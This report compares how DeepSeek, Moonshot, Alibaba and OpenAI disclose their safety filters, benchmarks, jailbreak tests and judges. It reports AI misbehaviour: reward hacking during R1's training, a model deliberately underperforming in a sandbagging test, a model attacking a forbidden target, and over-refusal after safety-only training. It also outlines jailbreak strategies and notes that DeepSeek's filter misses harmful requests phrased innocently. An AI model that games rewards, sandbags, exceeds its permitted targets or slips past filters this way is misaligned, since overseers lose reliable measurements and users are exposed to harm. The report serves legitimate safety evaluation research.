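DeepSeek calls the filter around its hosted service the risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in ethical and safety matters. If a keyword matches, it puts the message and R1's answer into a long prompt and sends that to V3, DeepSeek's general chat model. V3 checks the answer against a set of rules, and the system uses the result to decide whether to withdraw the conversation.

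The check begins only after R1 has answered, so a user may see a harmful answer before the system withdraws it. The keyword search covers only the user's message. If someone asks for something dangerous in innocent words and R1 supplies it, V3 never reviews the conversation.

DeepSeek prints the whole instruction, including its eleven rules. Some would suit any chatbot, such as those against hate speech, advice on crime and encouragement of self-harm. Less common rules forbid answers that predict earthquakes or stock market crashes within the next six months, promise to phone the user, or explain how to get around network restrictions, and require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The instruction gives some support to the idea that "safety" at DeepSeek includes obeying Chinese rules on content, although it governs the filter and not R1's training.

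DeepSeek uses V3 to check conversations against a written policy, as other developers use Llama Guard. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since any company that asked a language model to check conversations would probably write a similar instruction. DeepSeek says it chose V3 for "the balance between effectiveness and efficiency", which suggests that it considered alternatives, but it doesn't name any.

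This description helps trace adoption because the live filter, as DeepSeek described it in 2025, has no obvious place for an outside guard model. DeepSeek also recommends that anyone who hosts R1 set up a similar system with rules they choose, but doesn't point them to a ready-made guard model.

### Six benchmarks, two of them run by DeepSeek

The six public benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. SimpleSafetyTests has prompts about subjects such as scams, child abuse and suicide, and BBQ tests for social bias. Anthropic Red Team is the collection of attacks by Ganguli and colleagues. XSTest measures both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The other two are Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench.

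DeepSeek ran two of the supplement's six benchmarks itself, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, and marked those scores with asterisks. It took the other four sets of scores from HELM, a public leaderboard run by a research centre at Stanford University, and quoting someone else's results doesn't count as adoption. Stanford ran the "Anthropic Red Team" benchmark, so a reader who found that name by searching the supplement for tools might wrongly conclude that a Chinese developer had attacked its model with Anthropic's prompts.

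R1 scored between 95.3 and 97.5 out of 100 on the four borrowed benchmarks, close to its American rivals. DeepSeek doesn't name the judge that assigned these scores. It also doesn't explain whether HELM accessed R1 through DeepSeek's own service, where the filter would have been running, or through a company that hosts the model without the filter.

R1 scored 94.8 on the Do-Not-Answer benchmark. DeepSeek says it followed the official method, but the benchmark's makers used both GPT-4 and their own classifiers as judges, so it is unclear whether an American model graded R1's answers.

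### A new judge for HarmBench

DeepSeek is much clearer about HarmBench. It first used a judge it describes as LLaMA-2-13B, found the results unreliable and switched to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. HarmBench's own judge is a fine-tuned version of that Llama model, so DeepSeek was probably describing the official classifier. If so, the supplement records a developer trying an outside safety classifier and rejecting it, which release documents rarely do. DeepSeek gives no error rate or example, so HarmBench's makers can't tell what went wrong.

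The change also makes the scores hard to compare with HarmBench results published elsewhere. DeepSeek doesn't specify which of HarmBench's attack methods it used, if any, so its scores could come from plain harmful requests.

R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the risk control system and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response, which is reasonable for measuring how much harmful text reaches the user. But the model that people download doesn't include the risk control system, so the higher score applies to DeepSeek's website and not to the download.

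With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0 across the six benchmarks, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6. Its HarmBench score without the filter lowered that average to 85.9, the lowest of any model listed. DeepSeek gives a separate score without the filter only for HarmBench, so the 85.9 could be too high if the filter also helped on the other benchmarks.

DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to intellectual property. R1 wrote out song lyrics on request, including those of "What a Wonderful World", which counts as unsafe on HarmBench. This can't be the whole explanation, because copyright requests make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, and a model that failed only those would score 75. If DeepSeek ran all 400, R1 must also have failed at least 160 of the other 300.

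R1's written-out reasoning lowered its safety score. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the final answer, the score without the filter rose from 35.0 to 58.0. DeepSeek's harmlessness rewards had also covered the reasoning, but that part of the training seems to have worked poorly. V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 67.0.

### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek considered the public benchmarks too uneven in language, size and scoring to compare one kind of harm with another, so it built its own test. The test covers 28 subjects in four categories: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. For each subject, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, using a different instruction for each subject. The labels agreed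 with human judgements more than 95% of the time in a sample that DeepSeek checked, but it doesn't give the sample size.

DeepSeek chose the test questions and used an American model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answers met the standard. DeepSeek's instructions would have shaped those judgments.

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions. V3 did so for 17.6%, Claude for 10.7% and OpenAI's o1 for 9.0%. An older version of GPT-4o than the one used as the judge did so for 22.0%, so the judge doesn't seem to have been especially lenient toward its own model family. R1 did worse than V3 even though DeepSeek had trained R1 for harmlessness. The supplement doesn't explain why.

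DeepSeek's summary is more favourable than its results. DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. Only 6.6% of R1's answers on that subject were unsafe with the filter, but 28.9% were unsafe without it, the highest share of any model in the table.

The table below compares R1's main results, with and without the filter, to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's figures reflect any safeguards Anthropic runs around its service.

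| Measure | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 83.3 |
| Average of six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Unsafe answers, DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Refusals, DeepSeek's own questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| Unsafe answers, same questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
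| Refusals, same questions with jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek counted refusals separately on its own test questions because it prefers an answer that explains the risk to a bare refusal. The filter cut unsafe answers by about 17 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both safe and informative also fell, from 69.2% to 64.2%, a drawback that doesn't show up in the public benchmark scores. Claude's share was 85.7%.

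DeepSeek then extended the questions to 50 languages, using a language model it doesn't name to translate them and people to correct the translations. The full set has 9,330 questions, and a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, against 88.3% for Claude. DeepSeek describes the unfiltered score as "a moderate level of safety", although a chatbot that refused every question would score 80%.

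### Jailbreaks

For the last test, DeepSeek assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to its own safety questions. It used a model to label the answers as before, with instructions revised to catch manipulation.

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of these prompts, more than three times its rate on the plain questions. The rate was 36.4% for V3 and 26.2% for Claude. With the filter, R1's rate dropped to 4.3%, lower than on the plain questions. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing such a bad figure for its own model, especially one that applies to every downloaded copy.

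The filtered service gave unsafe answers to only 4.3% of the jailbreak prompts, but it refused 87.3% of them, leaving about 8% with a safe and informative answer. A service could reasonably refuse most of these attacks. But the test included no harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the filter would refuse an innocent user.

DeepSeek says it "developed" the template collection, which could mean that its staff wrote all 2,232 templates, or that they gathered many from the internet or other researchers' collections and edited them. In the second case, some of DeepSeek's red-teaming material could be American, and readers couldn't tell from the supplement.

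### How much DeepSeek relied on GPT-4o

Most lists of safety tools omit GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's safety report relied on it more than on any benchmark. If DeepSeek asked each model each question once, and used GPT-4o to label answers to the translated questions as well as the originals, GPT-4o labelled at least 44,000 answers before the jailbreak tests began, not counting those from HarmBench.

The tests also show that DeepSeek could get many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek reports how o1 answered the 1,120 questions in DeepSeek's own test set. OpenAI could not have published those results, so DeepSeek must have found a way to put the questions to o1, despite its difficulty in reaching the service from mainland China.

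### What the supplement adds about safety training

The first R1 paper mentioned harmlessness training without describing the data. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it used 12,000 harmlessness questions, in Chinese or English. It also says it trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each on ranked answers written by models. DeepSeek doesn't say which models wrote the answers or who or what ranked them, so Anthropic's public data and OpenAI's models both remain possible sources.

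DeepSeek's supplement cites a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers on training "a helpful and harmless assistant" once, as background on reinforcement learning from human preferences. The paper came with a public collection of ranked answers, but the citation shows only that someone at DeepSeek knew the paper, not that DeepSeek used the data.

A better clue is the instruction that DeepSeek prints in its training section, under the heading "Reward Model Prompt", for a judge that compares two answers. Its wording matches the judge's instruction for Arena-Hard, an American benchmark of open-ended questions, so DeepSeek reused an American instruction in its account of training. It credits Arena-Hard where it prints the benchmark's instruction near the end of the supplement, but not in the training section. The instruction favours helpful, relevant and concise answers and doesn't mention safety,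 so how DeepSeek ranked answers for harmlessness is still unknown.

DeepSeek also reports a typical case of reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model. As training continued, R1's reward kept rising while its results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the harmlessness reward model had the same weakness. That weakness could explain the 85.9% failure rate under jailbreaks, but a simpler possible explanation is that 12,000 questions were too few or did not include enough attacks.

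### The tools and their roles

The table lists the tools in the safety report and the training section, with the words that establish each role.

| Tool | Maker and country | Role | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Patronus AI and university researchers, United States and Britain | Result quoted from HELM | "obtained from the independent third-party evaluation platform HELM" |
| BBQ | New York University, United States | Result quoted from HELM | Same sentence |
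| Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic, United States | Result quoted from HELM | Same sentence |
| XSTest | University researchers in Italy, Britain and the United States | Result quoted from HELM | Same sentence |
| Do-Not-Answer | LibrAI and universities, United Arab Emirates and Australia | Test | "reproduced based on the official evaluation methodology" |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and universities, United States | Test | Same phrase |
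| LLaMA-2-13B | Meta, United States; probably in HarmBench's fine-tuned version | Judge in a test, tried and dropped | "led to unreliable evaluation outcomes" |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, United States | Judge in tests | "utilizing an advanced GPT version" |
| 1,120 safety questions | DeepSeek, China | Test | "manually created 20 Chinese test questions for each subcategory" |
| 2,232 jailbreak templates | DeepSeek, China; original sources unknown | Test | "developed a template collection" |
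| Keyword list and V3 review | DeepSeek, China | Filter | "deployed in the official DeepSeek services" |
| Harmlessness reward model | DeepSeek, China; source of data unknown | Training | "trained on a curated dataset of ranked responses" |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant paper | Anthropic, United States | Citation only | Named as background on reinforcement learning |

None of the six public benchmarks comes from China. The only outside safety tools DeepSeek evidently used were two benchmarks and GPT-4o, plus the judge it rejected, all in testing. The supplement lists no safety tool from another organisation for training or filtering.

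### What DeepSeek left out

The supplement doesn't mention Llama Guard or any other outside guard model, and the reference list has no papers on them. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek didn't use one in its live filter, because DeepSeek explains what did the filtering. It is much weaker evidence about the preparation of training data, where DeepSeek could have used a guard model to remove harmful text, or about internal experiments.

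DeepSeek published the review instruction but not the keyword list used to select conversations for V3. Outsiders can therefore rebuild only the review step of the filter, and can't reproduce scores that depend on the whole filter. The list would show what DeepSeek considers sensitive, which may be a reason to keep it private.

The supplement contains neither the full set of safety questions nor the jailbreak templates, and DeepSeek doesn't list them among the materials it released with R1. The supplement also omits the instructions DeepSeek gave GPT-4o for judging safety. It does have fifteen tables of sample questions and marking rules for capability tests, including a question about which stone tools Neanderthals used. DeepSeek could have added a similar table for safety with little extra work.

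The safety tables cover R1 and V3 but not the six smaller models released with R1, which did not go through the harmlessness stage of training. Many people who can't run the full R1 will use one of these smaller models.

### How outsiders judged the disclosure

Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, also worked on the Transparency Index, in which DeepSeek scored poorly on risk. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the basis for that score, cites the *Nature* supplement in its entries on data, so the assessors had access to it. Timing may explain part of the low score, because DeepSeek's safety report came out eight months too late to earn credit for results published at release.

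In the same document, Stanford CRFM quotes a DeepSeek policy page which says that the company uses filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement from its raw training data. The supplement doesn't include this information. DeepSeek earned a point for describing what it does to the data and another for explaining why, but none for how it carries out each step, because it doesn't identify the filters. They could be lists of words, classifiers that DeepSeek trained or a guard model from another company. If DeepSeek used an outside safety tool without reporting it, it most likely did so in this filtering.

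A researcher in AI governance criticised the paper on similar grounds in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and later explained why in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic notes that DeepSeek says how many maths and coding problems it trained on but not where they came from, how it collected them or whether they raise copyright issues. The same complaint applies to the 12,000 harmlessness questions.

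The critic's post calls the safety tests "very thorough" but objects that they are static, while real attackers change their methods. The journal article's abstract goes further and lists "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's risks. The objection to static tests is fair for the jailbreak test, which used a fixed set of templates and didn't adapt them when they failed against R1. HarmBench includes automated attacks that do adapt to their target, and Mazeika and colleagues had made them freely available more than a year earlier. DeepSeek doesn't say which parts of HarmBench it ran, so it's unclear whether it used these attacks.

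## Do other and later Chinese releases name their safety tools?

Some do, and the clearest example predates DeepSeek's safety report. In July 2025, two months before *Nature* published the R1 paper, the Chinese company Moonshot AI named the American tool Promptfoo in its technical report for the Kimi K2 model. Alibaba named more than a dozen outside safety tools that October, but in a paper about a guard model rather than its main chat models. DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 models has no safety section.

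### Moonshot and Promptfoo

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot. The safety section of the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) states that Moonshot chose Promptfoo "to generate adversarial prompts and analyze the responses", and links to the tool's public code. This tells readers who ran the tool and why, which is more than most model cards offer.

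Promptfoo builds each attack from a plugin and a strategy. The plugin sets the subject, such as hate speech, illegal drugs or leaked personal data, and the strategy sets the form. Moonshot enabled 47 plugins in five groups. The simplest strategy sends the harmful request unchanged. Others disguise the request by encoding it in Base64, add instructions meant to override the model's own, or reword the request repeatedly until a version works (an iterative jailbreak). The Crescendo strategy starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Moonshot doesn't list Base64 among its strategies but reports results for it.

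Moonshot ran the same kinds of attack on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, all Chinese open-weight models. It uses asterisks to mark scores copied from other developers in its capability table. The safety table has no asterisks, so Moonshot almost certainly tested all four models itself. The table below gives some of the pass rates, the percentage of attacks that a model handled safely.

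| Subject and strategy | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, plain request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Crime, iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Harmful content, iterative jailbreak | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Harmful content, Crescendo | 64.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| Security, iterative jailbreak | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |

K2 did best on some of these attacks and worst, or tied for worst, on others. Moonshot published both the good and bad results without journal referees asking for them. R1's sharp drop on questions about crime also fits what DeepSeek later reported about R1 and jailbreaks. Moonshot doesn't say whether it ran R1 from the downloaded weights or through DeepSeek's service, where the risk control system may have caught some answers.

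The differences between these scores are less reliable than the decimal places make them look. Moonshot generated three prompts for each pairing of plugin and strategy, or six where the plugin worked in both English and Chinese. The crime group has eleven plugins, and its jailbreak scores are consistent with a total of 66 prompts. On that total, K2 passed 38, Qwen3 passed 35 and DeepSeek-V3 passed 14. K2's lead over Qwen3 was therefore only three answers, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3 is too large to put down to luck.

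### Two companies that "used HarmBench"

Moonshot's list of plugins includes HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer, ToxicChat (a collection of real messages that people sent to a chatbot), and Meta's CyberSecEval, which tests whether a model will help with hacking. A search for "HarmBench" would therefore find both Moonshot and DeepSeek, and a simple count would record two Chinese developers that use it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek used HarmBench in very different ways. DeepSeek ran it as a separate benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under Moonshot's rule of three or six prompts per strategy, five strategies would come to between 15 and 30 HarmBench prompts for each model, while the full benchmark has 510 behaviours. Moonshot's pass rates also combine HarmBench with ten other security plugins, so nobody can extract a HarmBench score for K2. Moonshot's actual tool was Promptfoo, which came with the four datasets.

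The disclosure is weakest on how the answers were judged. Moonshot analysed them in Promptfoo and then had people review them over several rounds, with one reviewer for each test set to keep the standard consistent. It concedes that some subjectivity remains, and it doesn't name the language model that wrote the attacks inside Promptfoo or any model that graded the answers. DeepSeek disclosed more about this. If an American model graded Moonshot's answers, as one did for DeepSeek, the safety section omits a foreign tool that mattered more than any of the plugins.

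Moonshot also warns that some plugins involve calling outside software and make little sense for a model tested without it. It adds that some attacks lost their meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so a model may pass those prompts only because the attack was garbled. DeepSeek gave no comparable list of weaknesses for its jailbreak test.

### Alibaba's guard model and its rivals

Alibaba's Qwen team released its own safety tool, Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight guard models that classify prompts and answers in 119 languages. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the models have a third label, "controversial", for text that one service might allow and another might block. One version checks the finished answer, and another checks each token as the chat model produces it.

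In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compares its Qwen3Guard model with two generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, Nvidia's NemoGuard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and PolyGuard. The version of PolyGuard in the comparison is a modified version of one of Alibaba's own Qwen models.

The English test sets are mostly American too. They include ToxicChat, HarmBench, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis, WildGuard's own test and a moderation set from OpenAI. Two others, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, come from researchers at Peking University. Alibaba writes that it generally followed WildGuard's settings for its English tests. For the Chinese tests, Alibaba used its own model to translate four of the English-language sets and added a new set on politically sensitive topics, so the Chinese questions also came largely from foreign researchers.

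Alibaba must have run the American guard models itself, because nobody else could have scored them on its in-house political test. But it ran them as competitors, and the comparison doesn't show that it used Llama Guard or WildGuard to protect a Qwen chat model or clean its data. This is adoption only in a weak sense.

The political test suggests why a Chinese developer might pass over an American guard model. Alibaba reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses unsafe text or flags safe text. On the political prompts, the six models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and the Allen Institute scored between 5.7 and 19.8. PolyGuard scored 48.3, and the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in its strict setting. A company that has to keep such material off its service could hardly rely on Llama Guard as Meta ships it. That makes DeepSeek's decision to build a filter from V3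 less surprising.

Alibaba wrote both the policy and the test, so its own guard had an advantage. The political category covers deliberately false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures, and another company might define it differently. A version of Llama Guard with instructions on Chinese political topics might have done better. Without the political set, WildGuard's average on Chinese prompts rises from 55.1 to 73.8 and the largest Qwen3Guard's falls from 85.1 to about 83, which narrows the gap from 30 points to about 9.

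Alibaba's headline English average for Qwen3Guard is also inflated, because it counts whichever setting, strict or loose, scored better on each test set. A real service has to choose a setting without knowing which one a test's makers would have preferred. By Alibaba's method, the largest version averages 90.0 on English prompts, against 87.0 for PolyGuard. With either setting used throughout, it averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard.

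### Where the guard's training data came from

Alibaba discloses much less about outside tools in Qwen3Guard's training data. It trained the guard on more than 1.19 million samples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. It had language models write more prompts from seed prompts for each type of harm. Safety-trained chat models rarely produce dangerous answers, so Alibaba got those from a Qwen base model without safety training. It then chose the labels by a vote among several Qwen models.

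Some of the samples are answers from DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, because Alibaba wanted the guard to recognise harm in written-out reasoning and R1's reasoning was prone to it.

Alibaba doesn't say where the seed prompts or the human-labelled samples came from. They could be its own or from public collections such as Anthropic's. But it cites nearly every dataset in the test section. DeepSeek's supplement had the same imbalance.

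### American prompts in a Qwen model's training

In one experiment in the report, Alibaba went further and used an American safety dataset to train a Chinese model. To show that Qwen3Guard could help train a safer chat model, it retrained Qwen3-4B, one of its small models, and called the result Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, a training set by the Allen Institute for AI and university researchers.

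Alibaba had Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times. It threw out prompts where all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, since the model could learn nothing from comparing them. That left about 13,700 samples for reasoning mode and 6,700 for non-reasoning mode. Qwen3Guard scored the answers for safety during reinforcement learning.

The first attempt rewarded only safety, and the model learned to refuse 96.6% of requests in the mode without reasoning. Alibaba then added a second model to score helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The refusal rate dropped to 5.3%, below the 12.9% that Qwen3-4B had before the training. DeepSeek's filter also tended to become safer by refusing more requests, so it is useful that Alibaba measured the problem and fixed it.

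For the final test, Alibaba avoided Qwen3Guard as the judge to guard against reward hacking. It used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, and reported both sets of results. The two judges disagreed a good deal:

| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | Safe answers according to WildGuard | Safe answers according to the larger Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| After training for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% |

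The American judge was more lenient by 17 points before the training and nearly 12 after. If Alibaba had published only "98.1% safe", readers could not have known how much that figure depended on the choice of judge.

This is the best-documented case of adoption in any of the Chinese releases discussed so far. Alibaba explicitly states that it used WildJailbreak as training data and as a test, and WildGuard as a judge. But it did so with a four-billion-parameter model that it retrained to demonstrate its guard, and it doesn't claim to have trained its large Qwen models this way.

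### The guard paper and the chat models

Qwen's chat models did poorly on safety in the keyword survey by Chae and colleagues and in the Transparency Index, where Stanford CRFM lists Qwen 3 as the model assessed. Neither survey counted tool names, so the Qwen 3 documents may still name safety tools.

Alibaba's guard paper, which covers a separate product from the chat models, came out about five months after the Qwen 3 technical report. It includes a safety result for one of those chat models. Qwen3-4B gave safe answers to only about half to two thirds of the WildJailbreak test, depending on the judge. Anyone who checked only the chat model's release documents would have missed the paper and this score.

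The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of document have different readers. Readers expect a new guard model to be compared with Llama Guard and the usual test sets, so Alibaba had to name them. People choosing a chat model look at coding and mathematics scores. Alibaba clearly had half a dozen American guard models running in 2025, so if the documents for a later Qwen chat model mention none of them, that will be only weak evidence that its staff did not use one on the training data.

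### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in 2026 as a preview of two open-weight models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), would have been the natural place to repeat the safety tests reported in *Nature*, since DeepSeek already had the questions, the jailbreak templates and a judging procedure.

The table of contents has no entry for safety. DeepSeek reports 24 benchmarks for the base models and 22 for the finished ones, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and tasks that an AI agent carries out with software. None tests for harmful answers. The closing discussion of limitations covers the complicated architecture and unstable training. DeepSeek lists the *Nature* paper in its references but doesn't update that paper's safety tests in the evaluation.

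The description in *Nature* may no longer apply, because DeepSeek has changed its training method. For R1, it trained a separate reward model to score harmlessness. For V4, it dropped conventional reward models, and on tasks that a program can't check, the model itself now grades answers against written rubrics. If DeepSeek still trains for harmlessness, V4 is probably grading its own answers against a rubric that outsiders haven't seen.

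DeepSeek also now trains more than ten specialist models and then teaches one final model to imitate them all, instead of training one model on everything in a single round of reinforcement learning. It gives mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions as examples of the specialists' fields. One of the others could be a safety specialist trained on any dataset, and the description would still be accurate.

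Before answering, a chatbot has to settle small questions, such as whether to search the web, and companies often give these to a separate small model. In its chat service, DeepSeek has V4 settle them itself, using special markers added to the conversation. DeepSeek lists markers for searching, titles, the subject of a question, how authoritative the sources need to be, and which links to open, but none for a safety check. The risk control system that ran alongside R1 may well still run alongside V4, but DeepSeek doesn't include it in this account of the service.

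The V4-Pro release lacks even the incidental clue found in the first R1 paper, where DeepSeek attributed R1's low score on Chinese SimpleQA to refusals after safety training. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Pro scored 84.4 on the benchmark, compared with R1's 63.7. DeepSeek presents this gain as progress in knowledge. Some of it could come from fewer refusals, but there is no way to tell without a refusal count.

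DeepSeek does give details on other subjects. It identifies the exact version of Lean, the proof-checking software, that it used, and it names two foreign programs, Firecracker and QEMU, that isolate its agents' code. It leaves some scores blank for Moonshot's K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and explains that the companies' services were too busy to answer. In a coding comparison that includes Anthropic's models, it notes that it included outside models "strictly for evaluation purposes". It also addresses a flaw that Zhipu had pointed out in a coding benchmark, and reports a second score on a corrected subset. Chinese developers evidently read each other's release documents closely enough to correct shared tests. DeepSeek's discovery that HarmBench's judge was unreliable could have started a similar exchange about safety.

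### What changed in 2026

Other Chinese developers have been making more visible decisions about safety, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. On 10 September 2026 it reported Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents, and Moonshot's steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks.

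A company can make all of these changes in practice without naming a tool. Zhipu could have staged its release after many tests on American benchmarks, or after none. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is a little different because it continues a subject from the *Nature* supplement. DeepSeek seems readier to discuss that problem than harmful answers. Reward hacking makes a model less useful, so a company would want to solve it even if it had no interest in safety. The work is also unlikely to involve a guard model or a list of harmful questions.

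Outside testing has grown as well. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates frontier models independently. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. Results like these can show how a model behaves even when its developer publishes no safety section, but they can't show which tools the developer used.

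### The record by developer

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are three of China's most open developers, so they probably disclose more about their safety tools than other Chinese developers do. Tencent's reports, for example, which scored zero in the study by Reuel and colleagues, included no test of sensitive content and so named no tool for one.

| Developer and release | Outside safety tools named | Role | Main gap |
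|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot: *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, July 2025 | Promptfoo, with plugins for HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer, ToxicChat and CyberSecEval | Test | The models that wrote the attacks and graded the answers |
| DeepSeek: R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025 | Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, GPT-4o | Test and judge | Sources of the safety training data |
| Alibaba: *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, October 2025 | Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, NemoGuard, PolyGuard | Rivals in a comparison | Whether Alibaba used any of them on its chat models |
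| Alibaba: same report | ToxicChat, HarmBench, Aegis, XSTest, BeaverTails and others | Test of the guard model | Sources of the guard's seed prompts |
| Alibaba: Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, same report | WildJailbreak; WildGuard | Training and test; judge | Whether the larger Qwen models had similar training |
| DeepSeek: *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | None in the sections on training and evaluation | None | Safety training, safety tests, filter on the service |

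DeepSeek's report on V4, its 2026 flagship, does not include the kind of safety disclosure the company made in *Nature*. V4 is a preview, and DeepSeek may yet publish a safety report for the final version. The V4 report was not peer reviewed, so no referees could ask for safety details, and it resembles the 2024 V3 report more than the *Nature* paper.

There is also no sign that the R1 paper in *Nature* led other companies to name their tools. Moonshot had published its Promptfoo results before the paper appeared. Alibaba's report followed within weeks, too soon for the paper to have inspired the work behind it. Each of the three companies had its own reason to name its tools. DeepSeek was responding to referees, Alibaba had a product to sell, and Moonshot, as far as anyone can tell, had decided to include a safety section.

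## Do American developers name theirs?

American developers name many outside tests, mostly of dangerous abilities such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses or breaking into computers. They seldom name their safety training data or the model that judged the answers, and the filters they describe are their own products.

### Length is a poor guide

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 56 figures and 18 tables before its section on safeguards. The opening chapter reports seven safety findings without naming any outside tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* of the release makes the same points. The first outside test appears in the fifth chapter, on attacks hidden in web pages and files.

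xAI needed far less space. On pages 4 to 6 of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named six outside tests, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. They include WMDP (multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for weapons and hacking), CyBench (hacking tasks), MASK (whether a model lies) and a persuasion game made by its rival OpenAI. xAI also named Inspect, the British government's testing software. Names make a test traceable but not thorough, and xAI reported nothing on whether Grok 4 could do AI research by itself, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tested in their models.

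### What OpenAI names in the Astra card

OpenAI tested Astra on everyday harms such as self-harm and violence, using its own test conversations modelled on difficult ones from real use. It switched off the outer safeguards and reported how often Astra answered safely, but didn't name the judge that assessed the answers.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests used to include outside material. Its July 2025 card for *ChatGPT agent* named StrongReject, from which the company took known jailbreaks to insert into its own prompts. Astra's jailbreak prompts came from attacker models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which helps avoid testing the model on what it had already learned. The jailbreak section doesn't mention Promptfoo, the tool that Moonshot had named and whose maker OpenAI had agreed to buy.

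The chapter also shows the value of outside testing. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in web pages and files. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, then tried 1,810 of its own, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. OpenAI's figure would imply about 3% over 15 attempts if its attacks succeeded independently of one another. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ, but Gray Swan evidently found the model easier to fool.

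OpenAI named four public benchmarks for hacking (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench). It found that SEC-bench Pro's grader, which checks whether an attack exploits the intended flaw, couldn't reliably trace flaws to their source. OpenAI added an AI agent to do the tracing and sent the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. DeepSeek gave no such details when it rejected HarmBench's judge.

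Even when a developer names a tool, the name doesn't show how the developer used it. OpenAI used WMDP to find out whether its monitors would notice if Astra did badly on purpose. Astra's score dropped from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to underperform. xAI and Google used the same questions for their usual purpose, measuring dangerous knowledge. The Astra card alone includes several uses of ExploitGym. OpenAI ran it as a test of hacking skill, then planted an extra, forbidden target in the benchmark's hardest problems to see whether the model would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none.

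### Tests that other organisations ran

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra with their own tools, and OpenAI published the results. Like the scores DeepSeek copied from Stanford's leaderboard, these came from someone else's run, but OpenAI gave the testers early access and could have acted on what they found. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

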